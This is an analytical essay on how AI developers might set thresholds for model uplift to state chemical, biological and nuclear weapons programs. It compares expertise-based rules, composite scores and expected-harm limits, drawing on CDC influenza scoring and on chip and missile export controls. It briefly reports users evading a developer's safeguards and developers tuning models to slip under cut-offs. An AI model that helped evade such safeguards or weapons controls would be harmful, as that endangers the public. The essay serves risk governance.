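The case for CB-2 still depends heavily on the premise that scarce expertise is the main barrier, which Anthropic adopted fairly recently. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of which kinds of AI uplift were most likely to matter, and three months later it wrote one kind into the threshold.

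The rule fails in two ways if a program's main obstacle is something other than scarce expertise. Suppose the obstacle is a test facility that the program cannot build without inspectors noticing. A model that replaces the program's missing specialist would cross CB-2 without removing that obstacle, while one that helps hide the facility would stay below CB-2 even though it lets the program proceed.

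Franz's view that technical capability does not limit state biological programs and Anthropic's apparently conflicting view can both be right, because a state may have plenty of competent biologists but none of the few hundred people who could design something new. Nuclear weapons are more awkward for the rule, because CB-2 does not cover them although Franz thinks technical capability does limit state nuclear programs.

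Anthropic's report on misuse of its models in September 2026 offers some evidence about what skilled users want. It describes five cases of potentially dangerous biological research by people who had evaded Anthropic's controls. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that these people were "working scientists", though Anthropic could not be certain whether anyone intended harm. One of them wanted help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that this person was affiliated with a military research institute. They presumably understood the science and wanted help raising money. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that users rarely ask a model to build a weapon and that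 the threat comes from incremental, highly specialised assistance.

These cases show that scientists seek kinds of help that CB-2 leaves out, but they do not refute the premise. A working scientist is not necessarily one of the world's leading specialists, and people may ask a model for help with minor tasks because it can't yet do the hard part.

The bottleneck may also differ between programs. The table shows three invented programs, each with a different bottleneck, and the chance that each succeeds within ten years.

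| Main obstacle | No model | Model that replaces the specialist | Model that hides the work | Model that cuts costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specialist | 5% | 40% | 6% | 7% |
| Close inspection | 30% | 32% | 55% | 31% |
| Small budget | 20% | 23% | 22% | 50% |

Only the model that replaces the specialist crosses a threshold on expertise. It adds a total of 40 percentage points across the three programs, or 0.4 expected successes. The model that cuts costs adds 33 points but doesn't get the stronger safeguards. These numbers are invented, and with different ones it could easily add more than the first model. To place a single threshold well, the developer needs to know which obstacle is most common among real programs, and most of that information is presumably secret.

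One reply is that a developer should worry most about programs without specialists, since a program that has them may succeed anyway. This argument works better if the concern is how many states can build a weapon than if it is how soon they build one or how much they produce. Another reply is that even rich and experienced programs may lack the insight needed to build a novel weapon, so nearly all of them could face the same bottleneck. That is a good defence of CB-2 within its own field, but it would not justify a single threshold on expertise for known weapons.

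A developer could instead base the threshold on whichever input is the bottleneck in any plausible program. The developer would then have to list the possible bottlenecks and set a limit for each, which amounts to an any-one rule.

### A bottleneck that moves

Even if expertise is the right place for the threshold today, AI may change that. Once a model can do the specialist's work, the program's progress depends on something else, perhaps laboratory time or a scarce material. A later model that relieves this new bottleneck could matter just as much. CB-2 can't mark that increase in risk, because the earlier model has already crossed it and Anthropic has no higher threshold specifically for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards would stay in place, but Anthropic would have no set point at which to strengthen them again.

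Models can also make expertise less scarce without replacing anyone. Suppose a program has one specialist who can supervise two lines of work, and a model takes over enough routine work for the specialist to supervise six. The program gains as much as it would from recruiting two more specialists. But a team of recent PhDs with the same model still needs to recruit a specialist, so the model doesn't cross CB-2.

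Other companies' models could also change what the main barrier is. CB-2 refers to the expertise that is "currently" the main barrier, but its baseline is, for example, a world with only the AI models of 2023. If freely downloadable models could do the specialist's work by 2028, expertise would no longer be the main barrier for anyone with access to them. A new model with the same ability would still appear to remove a barrier when compared with 2023. Anthropic could revise the threshold, as it did in May, but it would first have to notice that the main barrier had changed.

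Adding a lower threshold would deal with some of these problems. For automated R&D, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding safeguards. It could also add one for novel weapons, covering models that significantly uplift well-resourced actors but cannot yet replace a specialist. Mythos 5 would have reached that threshold in June. But Anthropic would then have to decide how much uplift is significant when it comes from a mix of greater speed, lower cost and added expertise, a question that a threshold on expertise alone was supposed to avoid.

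## Scores that combine several dimensions

A composite score uses a formula to set how much combined help across several dimensions is too much. Several moderate gains can then count as a serious one, which isn't possible under a rule that requires a serious gain in any one dimension or under a threshold on scarce expertise.

### Ratings, weights and a cut-off

The developer might rate each dimension from 1 (no meaningful help) to 5 (help that transforms the program). This puts months and dollars on a common scale, so that saving 12 months and saving $50 million might both earn a 4. The developer then gives each dimension a weight, combines the weighted ratings into one number and chooses a cut-off.

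The usual way to combine them is the weighted arithmetic mean:

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the rating on dimension i and wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a developer rates two models on five dimensions with equal weights. Model A scores (5, 1, 1, 1, 1), so it gives enormous help of one kind and none of any other. Model B scores 3 on every dimension. The mean is 1.8 for A and 3 for B, so a cut-off of 2.5 on the mean flags only B. If the rule is instead to flag any model that scores 5 on at least one dimension, it flags only A.

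A falls below the cut-off because a low value on one dimension can cancel out a high value on another, which is called compensation. The weights determine how many points on one dimension offset a point on another. If time has a weight of 0.3 and cost has a weight of 0.1, one extra point on time makes up for three fewer points on cost.

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the ratings instead of adding them:

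G = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × rₙ^wₙ

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents the geometric mean as a way to limit compensation, in which a high score on one dimension offsets low scores on others. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, because the first country's high score no longer fully offsets its three low ones.

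The geometric mean works when low values are the problem, but the concern in a weapons uplift score is high values, which raise the geometric mean even less than the arithmetic mean. Profile A scores 1.8 with the arithmetic mean and 1.38 with the geometric mean. A developer worried about extreme gains needs a formula that gives high ratings more weight, such as cubing each rating, averaging the cubes and taking the cube root.

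| Profile | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Cubic mean | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.38 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 5 |
| B (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |

Under the cubic mean, both profiles cross the cut-off of 2.5. Raising the power further moves the score closer to the highest single rating, which is the one an any-one rule uses. The two designs are therefore ends of one scale, and the developer can choose a point between them.

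A composite score is most useful in the cases that the any-one rule handled worst. Model X came close to five limits without reaching any, while Model Y reached the limit for time but provided no gain on the other dimensions. If the rating on each dimension is the gain divided by the limit for that dimension, and all six dimensions have equal weight, X scores 0.73 and Y scores 0.17. Almost any government would also rank X above Y. A composite score also lets two assessors who reach different totals see whether they disagree about a rating or a weight.

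### How a pandemic score works in practice

The best-documented score of this kind is the one the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to compare influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not yet in people. Trock, Burke and Cox (2015) describe the method in *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*. Experts rate a virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements, such as how often it has infected people, how well it spreads between laboratory animals and how severe the illness is. Written definitions state what counts as low, moderate or high on each element. The score is the weighted arithmetic mean of the average ratings for the ten elements.

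The weights come from a ranking. Experts judged how important each element was, and a standard formula turned the resulting order into numbers. With K elements, the one in place k gets

wₖ = (1/K) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/K).

For ten elements, this gives the first a weight of 0.293, the second 0.193 and the last 0.01. Trock and colleagues print the last weight as 0.001, which looks like a misprint because their ten weights then add up to 0.991 rather than 1. The difference changes any score by less than a tenth of a point.

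According to CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* page, the tool assesses whether a virus could start to spread steadily between people (emergence) and how much damage it would do if it did (impact). Its ten factors are weighted separately for each question, and severity of illness ranks ninth for emergence but first for impact.

| Virus | Emergence score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu (2004 strain) | 5.18 | 6.60 |
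| H3N2 variant from pigs (2011) | 6.55 | 5.42 |
| H1N1 from wild ducks (1996) | 2.28 | 2.38 |

Both columns use the same ratings, but their different weights put the pig virus ahead of the bird virus on one question and behind it on the other. A score for state programs would have the same problem, because the gains that help a program succeed at all may differ from those that make its weapon more destructive. A developer that used a single set of weights would have to choose which of these to prioritize or lose the distinction between them.

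Missing evidence can lower a mean score, as happened when the CDC assessed H7N9, another bird flu. In April 2013 nobody yet had results on how the virus spread between laboratory animals. That element, which had the second-highest weight, received an average rating of 1.0, the lowest possible, and the emergence score was 5.2. A month later, after preliminary results had arrived, the rating rose to 7.0 and the score to 6.2. The April report did warn readers about the gaps, but the missing data still affected the score in the same way as evidence of low risk would have.

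An AI developer could easily repeat this by rating concealment 1 when nobody has tested whether a model helps a program hide, which would lower the whole score. It would be safer to enter the highest rating the evidence can't rule out, or to report the score as a range. The CDC's experts already give an upper and a lower bound with each rating, along with their confidence in the data.

The CDC's score also has a more limited role than a capability threshold would. The tool does not require officials to act when a virus passes a given score. According to slides from the National Academies, it has informed US decisions on developing and buying vaccines. Trock and colleagues describe it as one of several inputs to such decisions and warn that the score may create a false sense of precision. The CDC has kept using the tool since. ESWI, a European scientific group on influenza, relayed the CDC's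 finding that an H5N1 virus from a 2024 human case in Texas posed a moderate risk.

### Scores for AI tools and models

RAND produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index uses a composite score to assess specialised AI software, such as programs that design proteins, rather than general models like Claude. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes a six-step method that starts by defining eight categories of tool and ends with the composite score. The search found 1,131 tools, and the team selected 57 for full assessment. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short hackathon paper, list the score's inputs as misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability.

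RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (warranting case-by-case follow-up assessment). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apparently drawing on the same index, states that 61.5% of the high-concern tools were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. Zakaria's slides give no weights or formula, and the index does not name the tools it assessed, which Manlangit and colleagues take to be a deliberate precaution against misuse. The precaution is sensible, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether a tool's colour depends on one debatable weight.

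Scores that count a tool's availability are less suited to judging the risk from a state. Limiting a tool to approved researchers greatly reduces the danger from the general public, so a lower score makes sense for most purposes. But Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and open data. A government could probably build its own version of a restricted tool, and the lower score would then understate what its weapons program could do. Zakaria adds that the risk changes when someone connects such a tool to a general-purpose AI model that can plan and reason, which a score for the tool alone would not reflect.

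NVIDIA, which releases AI models as well as making chips, has published an explicit formula. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage process. In the first stage, staff rate a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings decides how much oversight it gets. A frontier model automatically gets a 5, so an independent committee has to approve its detailed assessment.

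In the second stage, staff score each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. The other four inputs can each be 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for hazards that last longer, arrive faster or are harder to detect or predict. Engineers use the score to compare hazards and to estimate how far a safeguard reduces them. Simkin and colleagues attach little meaning to the exact score and more to how hazards compare.

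NVIDIA's list of hazards includes CBRN risks, but the formula does not suit them well. Severity depends on how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, not on how many people it harms. Two equally likely attacks with the same duration, onset, detectability and predictability get the same score even if one kills ten people and the other kills ten million. The document's worked example, a model that can spread disinformation, also has a score of 49, which the formula can't produce because the highest possible score is 64 and the next is 48.

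No AI developer appears to have published a composite score for help to state weapons programs. NVIDIA comes closest, but its formula does not distinguish between a government and a lone attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI describe capabilities in words. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which summarises practice across the industry, describes frameworks that typically use two types of threshold in sequence, so the common practice is to check thresholds one after another instead of adding scores together.

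Researchers who compare such risks have also been cautious about combining scores into a total. Chan and colleagues sort biological AI into tiers by capability, accessibility and consequence, but call the tiers a heuristic and not a validated scoring system. Franz rates six types of weapon on eleven attributes but does not add up the ratings, perhaps because a total would hide differences between them. For example, he rates the casualty potential of radiological weapons as "low" but notes that their economic effect is high.

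### Trade-offs in missile and chip controls

Export controls have dealt with combined measures for much longer than AI policy has. In 1987 seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are to refuse nearly all exports of these.

A missile that falls short on one of these measures may still qualify, because governments must take account of the trade-off between range and payload under the regime's guidelines. Suppose a seller advertises a missile that carries 400 kilograms for 400 kilometres. If it could also carry 500 kilograms for 320 kilometres, it meets both limits. Allowing for this trade-off seems reasonable because engineers can exchange distance for weight at a rate set by physics. A composite score for AI uplift relies on a similar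 exchange, for example between money and specialists, but nobody has measured the rate, and some programs may not allow any exchange.

The limits depended on the weapon. The payload figure was based on a fairly crude nuclear warhead, and chemical and biological payloads can be much lighter. In 1993 the members extended the regime to missiles intended for those weapons, and a less strict category now covers rockets and drones that reach 300 kilometres with any payload. The United States has since loosened its rules for drones. In July 2020 it stopped applying the strictest category to those that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, and in September 2025 it announced that it would review drone exports much as it does those of crewed military aircraft.

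The American chip rules show how quickly a company can respond to a combined limit. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licences to export certain advanced chips to China. The main rule covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score was calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

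NVIDIA's A100 reached both the processing limit and the data-transfer limit. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence under that rule. A rule that applies only when both limits are reached is the reverse of one that applies when any single limit is reached, because a product can avoid the rule by falling short on either limit, however high it scores on the other.

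In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the transfer rate from the measure and relied on total processing performance and performance density, which is that total divided by the chip's area. A chip now needed a licence if its total performance reached 4,800, and the density limits covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine. NVIDIA then designed the H20 with a total performance of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. The government still imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales to resume that summer. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for some considerably more powerful chips, including NVIDIA's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

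AI developers could design models to fall just below a cut-off in the same way. Suppose a model has ratings of 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, for a mean of 2.6, and the cut-off is 2.5. The developer could train it to refuse questions about purchasing, which lowers one of the 2s to a 1 and the mean to 2.4. The model would then no longer require the stronger safeguards, even though its two largest gains are unchanged. This need not involve dishonesty, since the A800 really was slower at moving data and the retrained model really does help less. But a combined score gives developers a reason to make whichever reduction is easiest, and that will often be the one that matters least to a weapons program.

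RAND plans to publish a calculator that will estimate a biological tool's risk from the features and release plans its developer enters. It will also point developers to safeguards, though RAND stresses that it is not a safety certificate. If a cut-off on such a score had legal or commercial consequences, developers could use the calculator to find the smallest change that brings a tool's score below the cut-off. Under voluntary policies, an AI developer chooses the ratings, the weights and the cut-off as well as the model, whereas chip companies face a rule that someone else writes and can rewrite.

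### Who chooses the weights

Whether Profile A crosses the cut-off of 2.5 depends on the weight, w, given to the dimension where it scores 5. Its mean is 1 + 4w, so it reaches the cut-off when w is 0.375. The model would need stronger safeguards at a weight of 0.4 but not at 0.2, and no test of the model can determine which weight is right. Profile B has a mean of 3 under any weights. The choice of weights matters most for uneven profiles, which are also the ones people are likely to disagree about.

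Defenders of composite scores would have a panel of experts choose the weights instead of the developer. Agreement on the CDC's panel was surprisingly high, with 27 of 29 experts calling human infections the most important element for emergence. Experts can also rank elements more easily than they can assign exact weights. But the formula then converts the ranking into weights without considering how close the elements were. With five elements, the first gets 0.46 and the second 0.26, even if the experts thought them almost equal.

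This is why Trock and colleagues recommend a sensitivity test in which the analyst swaps two elements in the ranking and recalculates the score. A model with profile A scores 2.83 and crosses the cut-off if its strong dimension ranks first, but scores 2.03 and stays well below if that dimension ranks second. A developer that finds such a result can't rely on the score alone to decide whether to apply the safeguards, and the cautious response would be to apply them.

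Experts on state programs would also find it harder to set weights than experts on influenza, because the right weights depend on each program's bottleneck. The developer could draw up several sets of weights, such as one for a program short of specialists and another for a program under close inspection, and use the highest resulting score. That seems better than setting weights for an average program that may not exist, though each extra set makes a fairly harmless model more likely to cross the threshold.

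### Arithmetic on ratings

Even with perfect weights, a mean would treat the ratings as equally spaced. The ratings are ordinal, so they give the order of the levels of help but not the distances between them. A rating of 4 means more help than a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as much.

Suppose assessors believe that each level represents twice as much help as the one below it, so they relabel the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Profile A becomes (16, 1, 1, 1, 1) and profile B becomes (4, 4, 4, 4, 4), and both have a mean of 4. If each level represents three times as much help as the one below it, the labels are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, and A has a mean of 17 while B has a mean of 9. This reverses the ranking of the two models, even though neither model has changed and the levels are still in the same order.

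The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined a related practice in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity ratings. Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or even rate the smaller of two risks higher. He found that when more severe hazards tend to be less likely, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance would.

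His results are closely relevant to a formula like NVIDIA's, which multiplies ratings for likelihood and severity, though they do not apply directly to every weighted mean. Weapons attacks also fit the unfavourable pattern, since the worst are presumably the rarest. Suppose hazard P has a one in two chance of happening in a year and would kill ten people, while hazard Q has a one in 1,000 chance and would kill a million. The expected toll is 5 deaths for P and 1,000 for Q. On NVIDIA's scale, P might get 4 for frequency and 2 for severity, and Q might get 1 and 4. If they are equally easy to detect and predict, P scores twice as high as Q, although Q's expected toll is 200 times larger.

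A score in real units avoids the difficulty. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. It covers novices without state support, and a version for governments would need the estimates of success and harm that ratings from 1 to 5 were supposed to avoid. A more modest option is to keep the original units as long as possible, for instance by scoring months saved as a share of a stated limit, as in the comparison of X and Y. The developer still has to justify the limits, but a gain of ten months counts twice as much as a gain of five.

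### A veto for extreme gains

The remaining objection is that a mean can average away one severe gain, as it does for profile A. The simplest remedy is a veto, under which any rating of 5 triggers the safeguards whatever the total. The model then crosses the threshold if

S ≥ 2.5, or rᵢ = 5 for at least one i.

This rule catches both A and B. NVIDIA's process has a similar rule, in which the highest of the three preliminary ratings sets the level of oversight before anyone calculates a score. In the CDC's tool, no single rating can override the others, so a very severe illness adds almost nothing to a virus's emergence score, but the separate impact score makes up for that.

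Some models that provide serious uplift still fall below both limits. With whole-number ratings and equal weights, the most serious of these have a total of 12 and no rating above 4, such as (4, 4, 2, 1, 1). Such a model might worry a government's rivals a good deal. But the two limits together cover models with an extreme gain on one dimension and a low total, as well as models with moderate gains on every dimension, so the gap is much narrower than under either rule alone.

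The drawback is that the developer has to defend a veto level for each dimension as well as the weights and the cut-off. The cut-off may be the hardest to defend, because a score of 2.5 has no meaning without an estimate of how much risk a model with that score would add. Developers have said little about this so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining the level of risk they would tolerate.

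## Thresholds defined by the harm that could follow

An outcome threshold sets a limit on expected harm, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off score. The developer estimates how much the various gains from a model would increase the expected harm from state weapons programs, and applies stronger safeguards if the increase is too large. The developer doesn't have to choose weights for months and dollars, because each gain is weighted by how much it adds to the expected harm.

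### One unit for every gain

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

H = N × p × u × D

H is the expected harm over a stated period, such as expected deaths over ten years. N is the number of state programs, p is the chance that a program builds its weapon, u is the chance that a government uses the weapon once it has one, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The developer calculates H with and without the model and compares the difference with the limit.

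| Dimension | What a gain can change |
|---|---|
| Time | the chance of use, because the government has the weapon for more of the period |
| Cost | the number of programs, because more governments can afford one |
| Scale | the harm if used, because the program makes more of the weapon |
| Concealment | the chance of success, because inspectors stop fewer programs, and the chance of use, because a government can more easily disown a hidden program |
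| Expertise | the chance of success |
| Novelty of design | the harm if used, because defences may not cover the weapon |

Suppose ten programs each have a 30% chance of success, a successful program has a 1% chance of using its weapon, and an attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected harm is 3,000 deaths. A new model leads an eleventh government to start a program, raises the chance of success to 36%, and raises the death toll of an attack to 115,000. The expected harm is now 4,554 deaths, an increase of 1,554. The three gains of 10%, 20% and 15% add up to 45%, but the harm rises by 52% because the gains multiply. This model would exceed a limit of 1,000 additional deaths, but it would not trigger a rule that required a 25% gain on any one dimension.

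The formula also avoids some double counting between dimensions. When a program needs fewer specialists, for example, the salaries it saves count separately only if the saving leads more governments to start programs.

The effect of a time saving on u depends on the period the estimate covers. A program that finishes in 52 months instead of 60 has its weapon for 68 of the first 120 months instead of 60, so if the chance of use grows in proportion to that time, u rises by about 13%. Over the first 12 months, the saving would not change u. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period fits the business year but leaves out biological weapons that take several years to develop. For state programs, a period of about ten years seems more sensible.

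### The case for limiting risk directly

A risk limit uses the same unit for every kind of weapon, so a developer can be equally strict about chemical, biological and nuclear help. Koessler and colleagues warn that a developer using only capability thresholds may accept much more risk in one field than in another without noticing. A risk limit also requires the developer to say how much risk is acceptable before it sees the estimate, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that a worrying result is fine.

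A company can still adjust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty makes this easy. They suggest, among other remedies, having different assessors estimate different steps. In the formula above, one group could estimate the chance of success and another the chance of use, so that neither controls the total.

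Deciding how much risk to accept is at least as hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. If a developer limited the increase in the yearly chance of an attack with over 10,000 deaths to one in 100,000, almost any model that gave state programs measurable help would exceed the limit. For example, raising the chance of success from 30% to 36% in ten programs adds 0.6 expected successes. If each success had a 1% chance of being used, that would add 0.006 expected attacks over ten years, or 60 in 100,000 per year, which is 60 times the limit.

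A combined limit also permits some risks that separate limits would not. US regulators used to limit three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million each, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A launch with risks of 40, 5 and 5 in a million would have failed the old rule but passes the new one. The old limits resemble an any-one rule, and the new limit resembles an outcome threshold. The combined limit seems better if the aim is to protect people, since it makes little difference to them which of the three dangers they face.

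Because risk estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would use them mainly to set capability thresholds. The developer would choose a risk limit, model how the harm would occur, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. In the example with ten programs, each percentage point added to the chance of success adds 100 expected deaths. A limit of 1,000 expected deaths therefore becomes a capability threshold of ten percentage points added to the chance of success, and evaluators can test for that without estimating deaths at every release.

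*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, defines intolerable risks more broadly, as risks of severe harm to, for example, public safety or human rights. It recommends that developers map the likelihood of each outcome against its severity, leave a margin of safety and examine how capabilities interact. These interactions matter for state programs because a model might both save time and help hide the work. The paper offers a template rather than fixed limits, and argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

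It also concedes that estimates for rare catastrophes may give "a very broad plausible range." Suppose a developer estimates that a model will add between 100 and 5,000 expected deaths, and the limit is 1,000. A cautious developer would treat the model as over the limit. But if every estimate has a range this wide, the developer will treat nearly every useful model as over the limit, including many whose true effect is small.

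### Harm floors in law and company policy

American state laws already contain a harm threshold stated in deaths and dollars, but they use it to define which risks count, not to decide when safeguards apply. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a stated threshold. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people, and a later analysis puts it at more than 50.

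The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same floor in nearly the same words. The governor signed it in December 2025 and later signed an amended version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). OpenAI uses similar figures in its Frontier Governance Framework.

| | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
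| California, SB 53 | death or serious injury of more than 50 people | more than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act | death or serious injury of more than 50 people | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | more than 50 deaths | $1 billion |

An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the minimum in both laws but not the number of deaths in OpenAI's framework. The difference may matter little in practice, because OpenAI gives its figures as an example of severe harm, not a complete definition.

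A full risk threshold would specify how likely the harm must be, but neither the laws nor OpenAI's framework does. The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" indicates likelihood only very loosely. One reader might consider a one in 1,000 chance of a million deaths material, and another might consider it remote.

The laws let companies set their own capability thresholds. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York has a similar requirement, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company does not follow its own framework. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of CBRN harms, but it defines its CBRN thresholds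 as tiers of capability. This is roughly what Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that nobody has published the calculation that connects the 50 deaths to the tiers.

The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from December 2024, asked developers to say when they would stop because their safeguards could not keep risk below an "unacceptable level", as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* quotes it. That wording does not specify a number of deaths, so developers would still have to decide which level was unacceptable.

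### What "materially contribute" has to decide

A floor of 50 deaths does little to distinguish between state programs. Any program that aims at mass casualties would exceed it many times over, whether the model saved the program a week or five years. Some governments want such weapons only for assassinations, and the floor excludes their programs because a single assassination kills far fewer than 50 people. Both laws and OpenAI's framework refer to a single incident, so deaths from even a long series of assassinations would not be counted together. For every larger program, whether the threshold is met depends on whether the model materially contributes.

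New York's law does not define "materially contribute". One possible test, which Koessler and colleagues borrow from law, is whether the harm would have occurred without the model. Suppose a program would have finished its weapon in 60 months but finishes in 52 with a model's help. If the government uses the weapon in month 100, the harm would probably have happened anyway, so the model did not cause it under this test. If the government uses it in month 55, the model did cause the harm, because the weapon would not yet have existed without its help. A developer can't know in advance when the weapon will be used. Under a looser reading, substantial help with an important stage is material regardless of when the weapon is finished, which would cover most of the help a state program might want.

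The phrase makes it easier to combine gains because the legal test is whether the model contributes materially, not whether each of its gains does. An evaluator could therefore treat five modest gains as one material contribution. But the law doesn't specify how to combine them, so two evaluators with the same test results could easily disagree.

Other wording in New York's law narrows what counts. For weapons, the model must provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one. A model that cut a program's purchasing costs by a third might not qualify, because purchasing is ordinary office work. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Specialists may work faster with a model largely because it finds and summarises public papers for them, and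 a developer could argue that the exclusion covers this help. But a developer could not use the exclusion merely because a competitor's free model gives the same answer, so in that respect the law's baseline resembles a world without foundation models.

The law also exempts lawful activity of the US federal government, but it has no similar exemption for other governments.

### How likely a government is to use the weapon

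An estimate of expected harm needs a figure for the chance of use, and no test of a model can provide one. The historical record supports a wide range of figures. Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that about two dozen countries have organised biological weapons programs since the start of the 20th century, and that only Japan, during the Second World War, used such weapons on a large scale. One user out of 24 is about 4%. But if the programs lasted ten years on average, which is my assumption, the same record suggests a chance of only about 0.4% per program per year. An even lower figure might be justified, because the United States and the Soviet Union, the only two countries known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale, did not use them on that scale.

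The chance also depends on the weapon. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) lists chemical attacks by Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria, among others, so a figure based on biological weapons would be far too low for chemical ones.

The table shows expected deaths for the same ten programs as the chance of use varies from 0.1% to 5%, assuming a 30% chance of success and 100,000 deaths per attack.

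| Chance of use | Deaths expected without a model | Added if success rises to 33% | Added if success doubles to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 |

Expected harm varies 50-fold between the top and bottom rows, while doubling the chance of success only doubles it. With a limit of 1,000 additional deaths, two analysts could agree completely about what two models can do but disagree about whether to restrict them. An analyst who believes the 5% figure would restrict a model that barely helps, while one who believes the 0.1% figure would clear a model that doubles every program's chance of success.

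The number of programs is also uncertain, though less so. Cross and Carus estimate that the number active at once peaked at ten, in the late 1970s. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, citing Carus, puts the peak between 1915 and 2015 at eight, and says Western intelligence missed the programs of the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa, Chile and Rhodesia. Analysts have also suspected programs that did not exist. Poor Toulabi examined 42 alleged chemical programs and 21 alleged biological ones from 1946 to 2010, and found that about half of the states thought to have pursued or possessed these weapons had not.

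Governments could perhaps estimate the chance of use better, since they hold intelligence that AI companies lack, but I doubt this would narrow the range very much. Cross and Carus write that in most cases researchers don't know exactly why a state started its biological program, and that so little is known about Soviet plans for battlefield use that it is unclear whether the Soviets had any. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says there has been limited rigorous study of how to discourage states from developing biological weapons, compared with a large literature on nuclear ones.

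The same uncertainty affects a capability threshold based on a harm limit. At a 1% chance of use, a limit of 1,000 deaths became a threshold of ten percentage points. At 5% it would be two points, and at 0.1% it would be 100 points, which no model could reach if programs already had a 30% chance of success. Setting the threshold in advance at least means people argue about intent once and in the open, instead of each time a company wants to release a model.

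### A limit on the ratio

The developer can avoid estimating the chance of use by limiting the ratio of harm with the model to harm without it:

R = H₁ ÷ H₀ = (N₁ × p₁ × u₁ × D₁) ÷ (N₀ × p₀ × u₀ × D₀)

The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. If the model does not change the chance of use, u₁ and u₀ are equal and cancel out. In every row of the table above, the smaller gain gives a ratio of 1.1 and the larger gives a ratio of 2. Both analysts would agree that a limit of 1.5 catches the model that doubles the chance of success but not the one with the smaller gain. That limit would also catch the model with three modest gains, which has a ratio of 1.52.

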